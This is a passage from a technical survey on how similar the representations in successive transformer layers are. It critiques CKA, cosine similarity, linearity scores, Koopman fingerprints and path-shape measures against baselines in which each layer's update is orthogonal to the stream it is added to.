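| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.92 | 1.42 | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 1.54 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.94 | 1.47 | 24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.94 | 1.09 | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 1.34 | 32% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.96 | 2.30 | −18% |

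Neighbouring layers in Llama-3.1-8B have a CKA of 0.96, but uncorrelated updates alone would give 0.90. The gap from this baseline varies more by model family than by size. All three OLMo-2 models are about 40% below the baseline, and the five Pythia models are 23% to 28% below it. Only Gemma-3-12B is above it. The choice of measure made little difference. An unbiased version of CKA changed the results by at most 0.002 after division by the number of layers, and cosine similarity gave somewhat higher depths with the same overall pattern.

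In Llama-3.1-8B, the matched baseline with the measured update sizes widens the gap from 24% to 41%. With the matched baseline that includes the similarity between updates, the model's effective depth is 40% above the prediction. This baseline uses only the average similarity at each distance, and the real states are evidently more varied than those averages imply. In a separate experiment on a 12-layer model, weakening the residual path made the states much less similar only at settings where training also failed.

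Gahtan and colleagues often divide the effective depth by the number of layers. This makes comparisons between models unreliable, because the effective depth stays between about 1 and 2 while the number of layers varies from 6 to 64. Across the 16 models, the ratio has a rank correlation of −0.93 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Stronger models tend to be larger and have more layers, so this correlation could arise even if similarity between layers were unrelated to ability. Gahtan and colleagues advise against using the measure as a capability score.

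### States and updates

The same formula also gives an effective depth for the layer updates. In an artificial 32-layer model with uncorrelated updates, the effective depth was 8.3 for the updates and at most 1.8 for the states. With unlimited data, the updates would have had an effective depth of 32, but even unrelated vectors have a CKA above zero in a finite sample. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effective depth of the updates was only about 1.4, nearly the same as for the states. Across six trained models, neighbouring updates had an average CKA of 0.60 to 0.85.

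*Loop-μP* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, reports that the layer updates in its ordinary 48-layer comparison model have low cosine similarity overall and align only with those of nearby layers. This suggests that high similarity between layers does not mean they keep writing the same thing.

The two results are compatible because CKA ignores rotation. If every layer writes the topic of the passage into the stream, each in a direction orthogonal to the others, any two updates have a cosine of 0 but a CKA of 1, since both arrange the passages in the same pattern. Any two states also have a CKA of 1, however many layers separate them, while their cosine falls with distance exactly as in the orthogonal-update baseline. Orthogonal updates are therefore enough to produce the baseline cosine, but the baseline CKA also requires updates that are uncorrelated across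 inputs.

Real layers can hardly meet that condition, because they all process the same passage and read nearly the same residual stream. A gap of 20% to 40% below the baseline is therefore weak evidence of duplicated work, and it could arise without training.

Comparing each update with the stream it is added to can reveal differences that a high similarity between neighbouring states could easily hide. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) finds that in most pretrained models the updates are nearly perpendicular to the stream in the middle layers and increasingly aligned with it in later layers. In Pythia models fine-tuned on a relational reasoning task, the cosine between update and stream was markedly lower for questions that needed more reasoning steps. The addition works the same way for easy and hard questions, so this difference must come from the inputs and what the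 weights do with them.

### The argument from GPT-2's norms

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, argue that residual connections cannot explain the consistent geometry they found across layers. They averaged the states at each position over many texts to isolate the part that depends on position, and over the positions in each text to isolate the part that depends on the text. In GPT-2, the position vectors form a smooth spiral in layer after layer, and the text vectors cluster by topic.

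If each layer mostly passed on its input, that would be enough to explain why these shapes recur. Song and Zhong tested this by giving the 12-layer GPT-2 a sequence of 512 random tokens. After the first layer, the average norm of the states was 10.9 times that of the embedding, and after the last layer it was 110 times. The cosine similarity between the embedding and every later layer was close to 0. They conclude that the states change too dramatically for the residual connection to explain the recurring shapes.

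The orthogonal-update baseline predicts almost the same numbers. If the first layer adds a perpendicular vector that makes the stream 10.9 times as long, the cosine between the embedding and the new state is 1/10.9, or 0.09. By the last layer the cosine is 0.009, because the embedding, though still present in full, is a tiny part of the sum.

The position vectors in GPT-2's embedding have an estimated dimension of 15, and those after the first layer have an estimated dimension of 13. The two states are nearly perpendicular, which rules out direct inheritance from the embedding as the main cause of this similarity. The first layer seems to have written a similar shape in new directions and on a much larger scale.

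Between the first layer and the last, however, the norm grows only about tenfold. If this growth were even, it would be 23% per layer, and the baseline cosine between neighbouring layers would be 0.81. A spiral written by the first layer could therefore persist for many layers simply because nothing removed it. If Song and Zhong's last-layer vectors include the final normalization, the 110-fold increase also does not measure accumulation in the stream. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) leaves the last layer out of similar plots because this normalization drastically alters its vectors.

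Another experiment by Song and Zhong is better evidence that residual connections alone do not make the geometry smooth. They trained a four-layer transformer on addition problems, and its position vectors formed a jagged pattern. The lowest ten frequencies explained about 50% of the pattern, compared with more than 99% in GPT-2, even though both models have residual connections. The connections could still carry forward whatever shape an early layer produces.

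Averaging the updates of layers 2 to 12 by position, instead of the states, could separate these possibilities. If the spiral disappeared, the later states must have inherited it. If it remained, the later layers would be adding it too, though perhaps only because it was already in their input from the residual stream.

### Shared directions and large coordinates

Cosine similarity can also be high because of a few coordinates. The cosine between vectors u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖), so we can calculate how much each coordinate contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for pairs of random tokens in four older language models with 768 coordinates each. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine was 0.885, and three coordinates accounted for 97% of it. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than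 99%.

In their figures for XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If another layer kept the value of 180 but replaced the other 767 coordinates with unrelated numbers of the same size, the cosine between the two layers' states would still be about 0.99.

The residual connection makes high similarity between layers more likely, because once a layer writes a very large value, the addition carries it forward until a later layer cancels it. This value may have little effect on the model's output. When Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero, the coordinates that dominated the cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the predictions.

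The strength of such shared components varies between models. Schulte and Rügamer compared the last-token states of different prompts and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B, but only about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A higher cosine similarity between Pythia's layers could therefore reflect a larger component shared by all prompts rather than layers that do less.

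Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardizing the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's average over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. After this correction, cosine similarities agreed better with human judgments of word similarity, and the apparent decline in quality in later layers disappeared. To compare layers, one would calculate these statistics separately for each layer. The correction amplifies coordinates that barely vary, some of which may contain only noise. It also doesn't remove the inheritance between layers, since a standardized state still contains the earlier updates.

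CKA subtracts the averages but does not divide by the standard deviations, so it still depends mostly on the directions in which the inputs vary most. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) show this in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* by rewriting CKA in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variation. Each pair of components, one from each layer, contributes the squared cosine between them, multiplied by both their variances. If one component dominates in both layers, CKA measures little more than whether that component is the same.

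CKA can be close to 1 even when two layers share only half of their variance. Suppose that the shared half lies in one component, and that the rest of each layer's variance is spread evenly over 500 components unrelated to those in the other layer. The shared component contributes 0.5², or 0.25, to both the numerator and the denominator of CKA, and the others add only 0.0005 to the denominator, so CKA is 0.998.

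Nguyen and colleagues found large blocks of similar layers in image networks in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), and later traced them to a small group of images, often with the same background colour, whose activation vectors were far longer than those of other images. Removing the 10% of images with the most influence erased the block in all three networks they examined, and in one of them removing 1% was enough. The blocks also appear in networks without residual connections. Each layer inside a block still applied a nonlinear transformation to its input.

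CKA can miss the loss of important information because it is insensitive to smaller principal components. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. They had to delete 97% of them before CKA showed a larger difference from the original layer than it does between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights. By then, the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier trained on the vectors had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which measures the difference that remains after rotating one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible, met the same criterion after about 85% of the components had been deleted, when accuracy was 70%.

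This also limits what a drop in CKA can show. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* finds that in the Llama-2 chat model whose CKA drops at layers 4 and 12, the largest principal component stays nearly the same across layers, while the similarity of the top three components falls where CKA does. The drops could therefore come from a change in two components out of thousands.

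### Deconfounded CKA

Some of the similarity comes from the inputs themselves. Two photographs with similar colours will probably remain alike after a random network layer, so two networks can agree about which inputs resemble each other without having learned anything in common. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, propose a correction. Let K be the matrix of dot products between all pairs of inputs at some layer, and K₀ the same matrix for the raw inputs. The correction replaces K with

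K − αK₀

where α is the number that makes the remainder as small as possible. It then discards negative eigenvalues, so that the remainder is again a valid matrix of dot products, and calculates CKA as usual.

In one demonstration with 20 images, Cui and colleagues compared the first layers of two image networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise. The CKA score was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned version of it. After the correction, the scores were 0.43 and 0.72, a more sensible order. The correction also helped with language models they had fine-tuned on four different languages. One would expect a model to change more when the new language is less like English. The rank correlation between language similarity and model similarity was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the corrected version.

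The correction helps mostly in early layers. In a test of whether the scores could distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones, the corrected score identified every trained pair in the first four of eight blocks and almost none in the last four. Cui and colleagues suspect that in deeper layers the input's influence no longer takes the simple additive form the correction assumes.

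In the residual stream, regressing out the embedding removes the similarity that comes from the input tokens, but not the similarity between later layers that comes from carrying forward the same earlier updates. In GPT-2, the first layer's update is more than ten times as long as the embedding, so most of that second kind of similarity might remain after the correction.

Cui and colleagues also tried regressing out the previous layer instead. In a residual network, this comes close to measuring the update. If the update is uncorrelated with the state it is added to, the dot products of the new state are approximately those of the old state plus those of the update, so subtracting the old state's dot products leaves the update's. If the two are correlated, the correction also removes anything the layer computed that resembles the old state. Cui and colleagues report that this version detects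 similar networks better in deep blocks, but caution that it discards information from all the earlier layers.

### Untrained models can be smoother

A comparison with random weights avoids having to decide how correlated the updates should be, because the untrained layers also process the same passages. Gahtan and colleagues gave seven of their architectures random weights, five times each, and the results barely varied between attempts. Converted to average CKA over all pairs of layers, they are:

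| Model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Gahtan and colleagues call the effect of training modest because the ratio of effective depth to number of layers never changes by more than 0.018. However, for a 32-layer model, that ratio is 0.031 when all states are identical and only 0.061 at the baseline. The change of 0.012 in Llama-3.1-8B is about 40% of the difference between those two values.

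Training made the layers more alike in four of the seven models and less alike in three. High similarity alone is therefore not a sign of learning. In a model like Llama-3.1-8B, the learned part would be the drop in similarity, so it would be wrong to treat the similarity as the finding and the dissimilarity as noise.

Much of the drop in Llama-3.1-8B comes from the first token, though. The tokenizer puts a special marker at the start of every text, and at layer 2 the marker's vector has a norm about 310 times that of vectors elsewhere. When Gahtan and colleagues rescaled every token vector to length 1 before averaging, the gap below the baseline rose from 24% to 41%, close to the untrained model's 43%. Subtracting the average passage evidently doesn't remove this vector completely, possibly because passages differ in length and the first token has more weight in short ones. Training produces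 the long vector, but the vector reveals little about how the model processes the rest of the text.

Gemma-3-4B is a stronger example of learned dissimilarity. The trained model is only 2% below the baseline, or 31% below it after the same rescaling, while the untrained model is 44% below it with or without rescaling. The trained model's layers are therefore less alike than the untrained model's, even after rescaling. A 270-million-parameter version trained briefly was still 41% below the baseline, so the difference may appear only in larger models or after much more training.

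Pythia-1.4B also became less uniform as it learned. Its gap shrank from 44% after 2 billion tokens of training to 26% after 300 billion, although rescaling the token vectors raises the final value to 42%. In OLMo-2-13B, the gap stayed between 40% and 43% from initialization to 5 trillion tokens, so the average similarity of its layers hardly changed while the model learned nearly everything it can do.

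## Near-linear maps from one layer to the next

Researchers also compare neighbouring layers by fitting one matrix that converts the states before a layer into the states after it. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2024) reports a score of 0.99 out of 1 for this fit in language models including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. The score is surprisingly high given that attention, the MLP and normalization are all nonlinear. But the matrix predicts the whole state after the layer, and the residual connection carries most of that state forward from the state before it.

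### The linearity score

As for CKA, stack the vectors of many tokens before and after a layer into matrices X and Y and subtract the column averages. Dividing each matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries gives X̃ and Ỹ. The score is

linearity = 1 − min ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²

where the minimum is over all square matrices A. This is the R² of an ordinary linear regression, the share of the variance in the new states that a linear function of the old states explains.

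Because A can be any matrix, the score doesn't reflect changes that would alter cosine similarity or CKA. The quarter turn and the threefold stretch in the earlier four-input example would both score 1. A high score also doesn't mean a token follows a straight path through the layers, since a linear map can turn the stream at every step.

This flexibility makes overfitting easy, because the score is computed on the same tokens used to fit the matrix. With fewer tokens than vector entries, a matrix can usually fit any targets exactly. *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) reports almost perfectly linear behaviour in two models that process both images and text. Its text scores come from 1,563 tokens with 4,096 entries each, so a single fit to all of them could score 1 even if the targets were random. Its image scores come from 21,964 tokens and are less exposed to this problem.

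### How much the addition contributes

Let F be the matrix of layer updates, also with its column averages subtracted, so that Y = X + F. Suppose that no linear function of the state predicts any part of the update. The best matrix is then the identity, which copies the old state, and the error is the whole update. Since F is uncorrelated with X, their sums of squares add up, and the score is

‖X‖² / (‖X‖² + ‖F‖²) = 1 / (1 + r²)

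Here r is the update ratio calculated from the variation between tokens. The result is the square of the baseline cosine. For r = 0.1, the result is 0.990.

A layer can therefore score 0.99 even when its updates are wholly nonlinear. For example, if x follows a standard normal distribution and a layer adds 0.07(x² − 1) to it, the best straight line through the updates is flat and explains none of their variance. A straight line still explains 99% of the variance in the new values.

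More generally, let s be the share of the update's variance that a linear map explains. If the updates are perpendicular to the states on average, the score is (1 + sr²) / (1 + r²).

| Update ratio r | Score if s = 0 | Score if s = 0.5 | Score if s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.996 |
| 0.3 | 0.917 | 0.959 | 0.992 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.950 |

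At r = 0.1, the score ranges only from 0.990, when the update is unpredictable, to 1, when it is perfectly linear. A score of 0.99 could also come from r = 0.3 with 88% of the update linearly predictable, so telling these cases apart requires measuring r.

A single extreme token could have the same effect. If one vector in a sample of 1,000 tokens were as long as the first token's vector in Llama-3.1-8B, it would account for about 99% of the total sum of squares. A matrix that fitted only that token would then score about 0.99.

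Small errors also accumulate over many layers. If r is 0.1 at every layer and no update is linearly predictable from earlier states, a linear map across 32 layers explains only 73% of the variance.

Razzhigaev and colleagues recognized part of the problem. They observed that each layer adds a vector with a very low norm, and they found that linearity fell sharply when they subtracted the old state and scored the difference. This correction works only if the difference is rescaled by its own norm. Mussabayev and Mussabayev print a formula without this step. It always gives the same value as the ordinary score because the linear map A can absorb the subtracted state.

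In the follow-up paper *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measure each token's nonlinearity as the error of the same state-to-state map. If that map is close to the identity, the error is close to the length of the update, so a token counts as linear when the layer changes it little. They find that tokens whose vectors retain the most information about the preceding text, often articles and punctuation marks, tend to have the smallest errors. The correlations range from 0.05 to 0.56 across 13 models. These tokens may have small errors only because their updates are shorter.

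An earlier study, *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023), fitted matrices between pairs of layers in GPT-2 and BERT and tested them on new sentences against a baseline that copies the earlier layer's state unchanged. The fitted matrices did better throughout, and in BERT copying failed between most layers. The improvement over copying shows that some of what the layers add is linearly predictable. A high score for the whole state would not show this on its own.

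### Linearity during training

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the average linearity score gradually fell during pretraining in every model whose checkpoints they examined, so a high score doesn't require extensive training. They conclude that pretraining makes layers more nonlinear. But by their description, these scores include the carried-over state, so the scores may have fallen only because the updates became longer relative to the stream. For example, a change from constant updates to norm growth of 4.5% per layer would lower the baseline score at layer 20 from 0.95 to 0.92, though it would raise the score in the first few layers.

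Fine-tuning seemed to have the opposite effect. Linearity rose in all 28 combinations of model and task, by 0.004 to 0.382. But these figures exclude the carried-over state, so the contrast with pretraining could come from using two different scores.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also trained small models with an added penalty,

λ · Σ (1 − cos(h(l), h(l−1)))

which pushes the states at neighbouring layers to point in the same direction. They used models with 150 million and 650 million parameters and a training set of simple stories and textbook-style passages. The penalty made the layers less linear once the carried-over state was excluded. It also raised the larger model's average on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, from 43.3 to 46.1, and the smaller model's from 41.1 to 42.8.

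They call the outcome contradictory and suggest that the model compensates for more similar states with stronger nonlinear processing. Whether or not that is right, the two effects are compatible, because the penalty limits how far an update turns the stream but does not directly limit how nonlinearly the update depends on the state. The experiment shows that similarity between layers and linearity of updates can move in opposite directions.

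### Predicting the step instead of the state

In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) fits maps that predict only the update a layer makes, or step, so a map can't score well just by copying its input. The study mainly tracks averages across positions. For each token in the vocabulary of Pythia-160M, Quemy found the positions where that token came next and averaged the residual stream over them at every layer. The trajectory for "dog" is thus the sequence of layer averages at positions just before "dog". Text from 25,000 Wikipedia articles gave 25,268 trajectories, of which Quemy used 80% to fit the maps and the rest to test them.

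An affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) explained between 57% and 91% of the variance in the steps, depending on the layer. If r were 0.3, these values would correspond to linearity scores of 0.96 and 0.99, so scoring the states would have hidden most of the difference between layers.

Quemy then used a neural network to look for nonlinear structure that the affine map had missed. The network explained only another 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points of the variance. To check how much nonlinearity the network could miss, Quemy also planted a known nonlinear term in the data, and the network recovered 55% of it. After correction for this shortfall, the median non-affine share of the step was 3.4%. For 64,000 individual states, without averaging, the median was 17%, with a range of 2% to 25% across layers.

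This does not mean that the individual steps are 83% linear, because the non-affine share includes only what a nonlinear function of the state at the same position can predict. Neither the affine map nor the network received the information that attention brings in from other positions. At the layer where the affine map did worst on individual states, it explained 45% of the variance. Even if the non-affine share there were 25%, the highest in the range, 30% of the variance would remain unexplained.

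The full-width results come from one small model. There is also no untrained version for comparison, so the results can't show how much of the linear predictability is learned.

### Why averages look linear and projections look curved

Averages vary less than individual states, and a curve is closer to a straight line over a shorter range. For example, if a layer's update is x + 0.32x² and x is normally distributed with variance 1 across individual states, the squared term accounts for 17% of the update's variance. Averaging the states that precede each vocabulary token gives one average per token. If these averages are normally distributed with variance 0.1, and the spread around them is the same for every token, the squared term accounts for 2% of the variance in the averaged updates. The spread within each group adds only a constant, which the affine map absorbs.

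Reducing the number of dimensions makes the map between layers look less linear. One of Quemy's methods relies on nearest neighbours, which work poorly in high dimensions, so part of the study reduces the 768 coordinates to 16. In this smaller space, a quadratic map fit better than an affine map at all 12 transitions between layers, with a median R² of 0.83 against 0.69.

A step that is linear in all the coordinates can look nonlinear when some of them are hidden. Suppose all states lie on the curve y = x² and a layer adds 0.1y to x. This update is linear in x and y, but if only x is visible, the layer appears to add 0.1x² to x.

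To test for this effect, Quemy built steps that were affine in all 768 dimensions and applied them to the real states. In 16 dimensions, the quadratic map still did better at all 12 transitions, with 88% of the margin it had on the real steps. When the states came from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance, it did better at none of them. In a Gaussian distribution, the best prediction of the hidden coordinates is a linear function of the visible ones, so hiding them creates no curvature. Most of the apparent curvature in 16 dimensions therefore comes from the shape of the set of states. The 17% for individual states at full width is much better evidence of nonlinear layers.

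### MLPs without the residual path

Another way to exclude the carried-over state is to predict an MLP's output directly. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) fitted the best affine map from input to output for every MLP in three 12-layer models. On held-out tokens, the maps explained between 22% and 99.6% of the variance. Both extremes occurred in GPT-2, although all its MLPs have the same design.

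GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have the same width, number of layers and activation function, but the affine map explained 95% of the variance in GPT-2's second MLP and only 45% in Pythia's. Whipp concludes that this kind of linearity is learned rather than architectural. The comparison rules out size and activation function as explanations, but Pythia also runs attention and the MLP in parallel instead of one after the other, so an untrained control would strengthen the case.

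A high R² can be misleading even without the carried-over state. In GPT-2's third MLP, the affine map explained 99.6% of the output variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along one direction. For the median output coordinate, the map explained only 16%. In llama-160m, the map explained 96% of the variance in the first MLP's output, but replacing the MLP with the map raised perplexity from about 41 to about 117.

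In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) ran the same kind of test on larger models. Replacing any single MLP in GPT-2 Large with its best linear approximation raised perplexity by at most 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase was under 4% in layers 7 to 15, but 513% in the first layer. A small increase could mean either that the MLP is nearly linear or that the model hardly depends on it. Comparing it with the increase from deleting the MLP would help distinguish these explanations.

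Balogh also tried to identify tokens that consistently need nonlinear processing. The drop in performance from linearizing a given token in one set of Wikipedia articles had almost no correlation with the drop in another (0.04). The same token needs the nonlinearity in some contexts but not in others, and averaging over contexts tends to hide these differences.

The poorly fitted part of an update may affect the model's output more than its size suggests. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, fitted separate maps to small neighbourhoods of states and substituted their predictions for the real states. Larger errors went with larger changes in the output, with average rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. However, larger random errors would probably also change the output more, so showing that the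 unfitted part has a greater effect would require a comparison with random errors of the same length.

### What the residual stream is linear in

Some interpretability methods appear to depend on linearity. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state to get a provisional prediction. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the architecture alone doesn't justify either method.

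The residual stream is a sum of sublayer outputs, each with a weight of 1, so it is linear in those outputs. The same is trivially true of a network without residual connections, where the latest layer has a weight of 1 and all the others have a weight of 0. The stream is not linear in the previous layer's states, because normalization and the MLP are nonlinear. Adding a vector v at one layer also changes the updates that later layers compute, so the total change in a later state is not simply v and need not be any simple function of v.

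The comparison with other networks leaves out the fact that v persists in a residual stream, but this persistence does not determine how later layers respond to v.

A high linearity score doesn't determine how a layer responds to a small change in its input either. Suppose that x has a standard normal distribution and a layer outputs x + 0.1 sin(100x). The linearity score is 0.995, but the slope varies between −9 and 11, so a tiny change in x could be magnified up to eleven times, or reversed and magnified up to nine times. The score measures the average fit over the observed states, while steering depends on the response to a change at one particular state.

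Hewitt does accept that the model's output scores are linear in its final state and that additive interventions often work in experiments. He suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions on which such interventions work. The architecture still wouldn't guarantee that they work, so he recommends judging each method by its results.

### Koopman analysis

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, use the near-linearity of layers to compare how models process different topics. Koopman theory represents a nonlinear system by a linear operator that acts on functions of its state. For each topic, Kayal and Dashti fit one matrix of rank 100 to all the layer transitions for 100 questions. The space spanned by 50 of the matrix's eigenvectors, or modes, is the topic's "fingerprint". They calculate fingerprints for the 57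 MMLU subjects, using seven Qwen and Llama models.

In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-3B, the fitted matrix had an R² of about 0.99. Kayal and Dashti cite the 0.99 from Razzhigaev and colleagues as independent support, but both figures include the carried-over state. Kayal and Dashti's comparison with an identity baseline, which simply copies the previous state, is more informative. On five subjects, the baseline had an average relative error of 0.245, and the fitted matrix reduced it to 0.190. Squaring these averages suggests that the matrix explained roughly 40% of the squared length of the steps between layers, so a smaller linear component remains after the carried-over state is subtracted.

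The evidence for where nonlinearity occurs is weaker. R² was −0.04 for the first transition and 0.73 for the last, which Kayal and Dashti interpret as strong nonlinearity at the input and output. But a single matrix had to fit every transition, so a perfectly linear first transition that needed a different matrix would also have had a low R². A nonlinear kernel method did worse than the linear map, and from this they conclude that a linear map is sufficient. The kernel method's lowest error was 0.64, more than twice the error from copying the previous state, so the comparison mainly shows that this method fitted badly.

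The fingerprints do identify topics. When Kayal and Dashti divided each subject's questions into two halves, 97% of the fingerprints from one half were closest to the same subject's fingerprint from the other. When they compared different subjects, each subject's nearest fingerprint came from the same broad category 72% of the time, compared with 24% by chance. These results don't require the layers to be linear.

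It is less clear that the fingerprints show how the model processes a topic. If every layer only copied its input, the fitted matrix would project onto the 100 main directions of the states, and its modes would span the same space as a principal component analysis that ignored the order of the layers. Selecting 50 modes instead of using all 100 did not change the 72% category match. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare the fingerprints with static summaries such as a topic's average state, so the similar fingerprints of econometrics and machine learning could reflect similar states rather than a shared computation.

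## The shape of a token's path through the layers

To study how one layer's update relates to the next one's, researchers treat a token's states at successive layers as points on a path, with the updates as its steps. A map fitted between two layers doesn't show this relationship. Researchers measure the path's length and how sharply it turns, and they often draw it in two dimensions. The residual connection keeps neighbouring points close together relative to their distance from the origin, but it doesn't constrain the direction of each step. A path can therefore look smooth when judged by the relative distance between neighbouring points, even if it turns sharply at each step.

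### Length, turning angle and line-shape score

The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its updates. Dividing it by the straight-line distance between the path's two ends gives the length-to-chord ratio, which is 1 for a straight path. The turning angle is the angle between two consecutive updates. It is 0 if the path continues straight ahead, 90 degrees (1.57 radians) for a right-angle turn and 180 degrees for a reversal. The line-shape score is similar to the length-to-chord ratio, but it first rescales every update to length 1. If u(1), …, u(L) are the rescaled updates of a model with L layers, then

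line-shape score = L / ‖u(1) + … + u(L)‖

A straight path again scores 1. A path that steps by (1, 0) and then by (0, 1) makes a right-angle turn, and its length-to-chord ratio and line-shape score are both 2/√2, or about 1.41.

These measures use only the differences between states, so the carried-over state cancels out. They still need a baseline, because random updates are nearly perpendicular. If L updates of length 1 are exactly perpendicular, every turn is a right angle and their sum has length √L, so the line-shape score is √L, or 5.7 for a 32-layer model. After 32 such updates, the last two states can have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though the path has turned by 90 degrees at every layer.

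The length-to-chord ratio is also √L for perpendicular updates of equal length, but it is lower if their lengths differ. With 32 updates that grow by 4.5% per layer, it is 5.3. If one update is ten times as long as each of the others, it is 3.6. The line-shape score doesn't depend on the updates' lengths, but it gives a tiny update as much weight as a large one.

Recent papers still use such measures without reference to this baseline. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) calculates an average turning angle and a length-to-chord ratio for each word. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) estimates a model's uncertainty from features of the path, including net displacement divided by path length, the inverse of the length-to-chord ratio. It describes this inverse ratio as approaching zero when updates cancel,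 but perpendicular updates of equal length, which don't cancel, give a ratio of only 0.18 in a 32-layer model and 0.11 in an 80-layer one. The paper's features don't depend on the scale of the vectors, which helps when comparing models of different widths, but comparing models of different depths would need a further correction.

Some practical evidence favors working with updates instead of states. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) trained the same type of classifier on each. With one training set, the classifier that used states did slightly better on average across datasets. With another, whose prompts usually include a paragraph of factual context, the state classifier transferred much worse to other datasets than the update classifier. The paper attributes this to large components in the states that are tied to the words of the context, which the classifier learns to rely on.

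### Training straightens the path

Aubry and colleagues calculated line-shape scores for their collection of language models and found an average of 6.54 at initialization and 4.25 after training. Perpendicular updates would give a score of √L, which averages about 5.8 across the 12- to 80-layer models in their table. On average, trained models therefore take straighter paths than this baseline, and untrained models take slightly more crooked ones. Checkpoints of Pythia-12B show the paths becoming straighter during training in early, middle and late layers.

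The final normalization may explain why the untrained models score above the baseline. In Aubry and colleagues' description, the last state on the path has usually been normalized. If the residual stream has grown longer than a normalized vector, the last step points back towards the origin. In a 32-layer model with 31 perpendicular updates and an embedding short enough to ignore, a final step straight back raises the score from 5.7 to 7.0. The same step would make the paths of trained models look more crooked than the layers alone make them.

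The straightening is smaller than the scores suggest. If c is the average cosine between all pairs of different updates, the line-shape score is

√(L / (1 + (L − 1)c))

In a 32-layer model, a score of 4.25 requires an average cosine between updates of only 0.025. This could happen if each layer put 2.5% of its update's squared length into one shared direction. If only neighbouring updates were aligned, their cosine would have to be 0.40, which is a turn of 66 degrees at each layer. *Loop-μP* found updates aligned only with those of nearby layers, which suggests something closer to the second case. In both cases, the path is much more like a random walk than a straight line.

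The straightness is absent at initialization, so training produces it. Aubry and colleagues link it to an alignment between the Jacobians of different layers, and note that residual networks for image recognition also develop straight paths. But a shared direction can be unrelated to the text. If each layer added a little of the same constant vector to every token, the path would become straighter without changing how the model distinguishes tokens. Subtracting each layer's average update over many tokens and recalculating the score would show how much of the straightness remains.

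### Crooked paths in BERT and its relatives

Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, report the opposite, that tokens' paths are more crooked than random ones. They draw an analogy with general relativity, in which context bends a token's path as mass bends light. To test it, they followed one noun or verb from each of 100 sentences through BERT and related models. For each word, they generated 1,000 random paths with the same step lengths as the measured path but a random direction for every step. They counted turns below 80 degrees as flat and those above 100 degrees as sharp.

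| Model | Layers | √L | Length-to-chord ratio, random paths | Length-to-chord ratio, measured | Flat turns | Sharp turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 6 | 2.45 | 2.39 | 3.29 | 18% | 14% |
| BERT base | 12 | 3.46 | 3.42 | 5.29 | 2% | 2% |
| BERT large | 24 | 4.90 | 4.72 | 10.07 | 23% | 5% |
| RoBERTa large | 24 | 4.90 | 4.62 | 5.05 | 24% | 1% |

The random paths have ratios close to √L, as expected, and almost none of their turns are flat or sharp. Di Sipio and colleagues treat the higher measured ratios as evidence that the space of representations is curved. But these models use Post-LN, which keeps the residual stream at a roughly constant distance from the origin, so their paths can't drift steadily away from the starting point as the random paths do.

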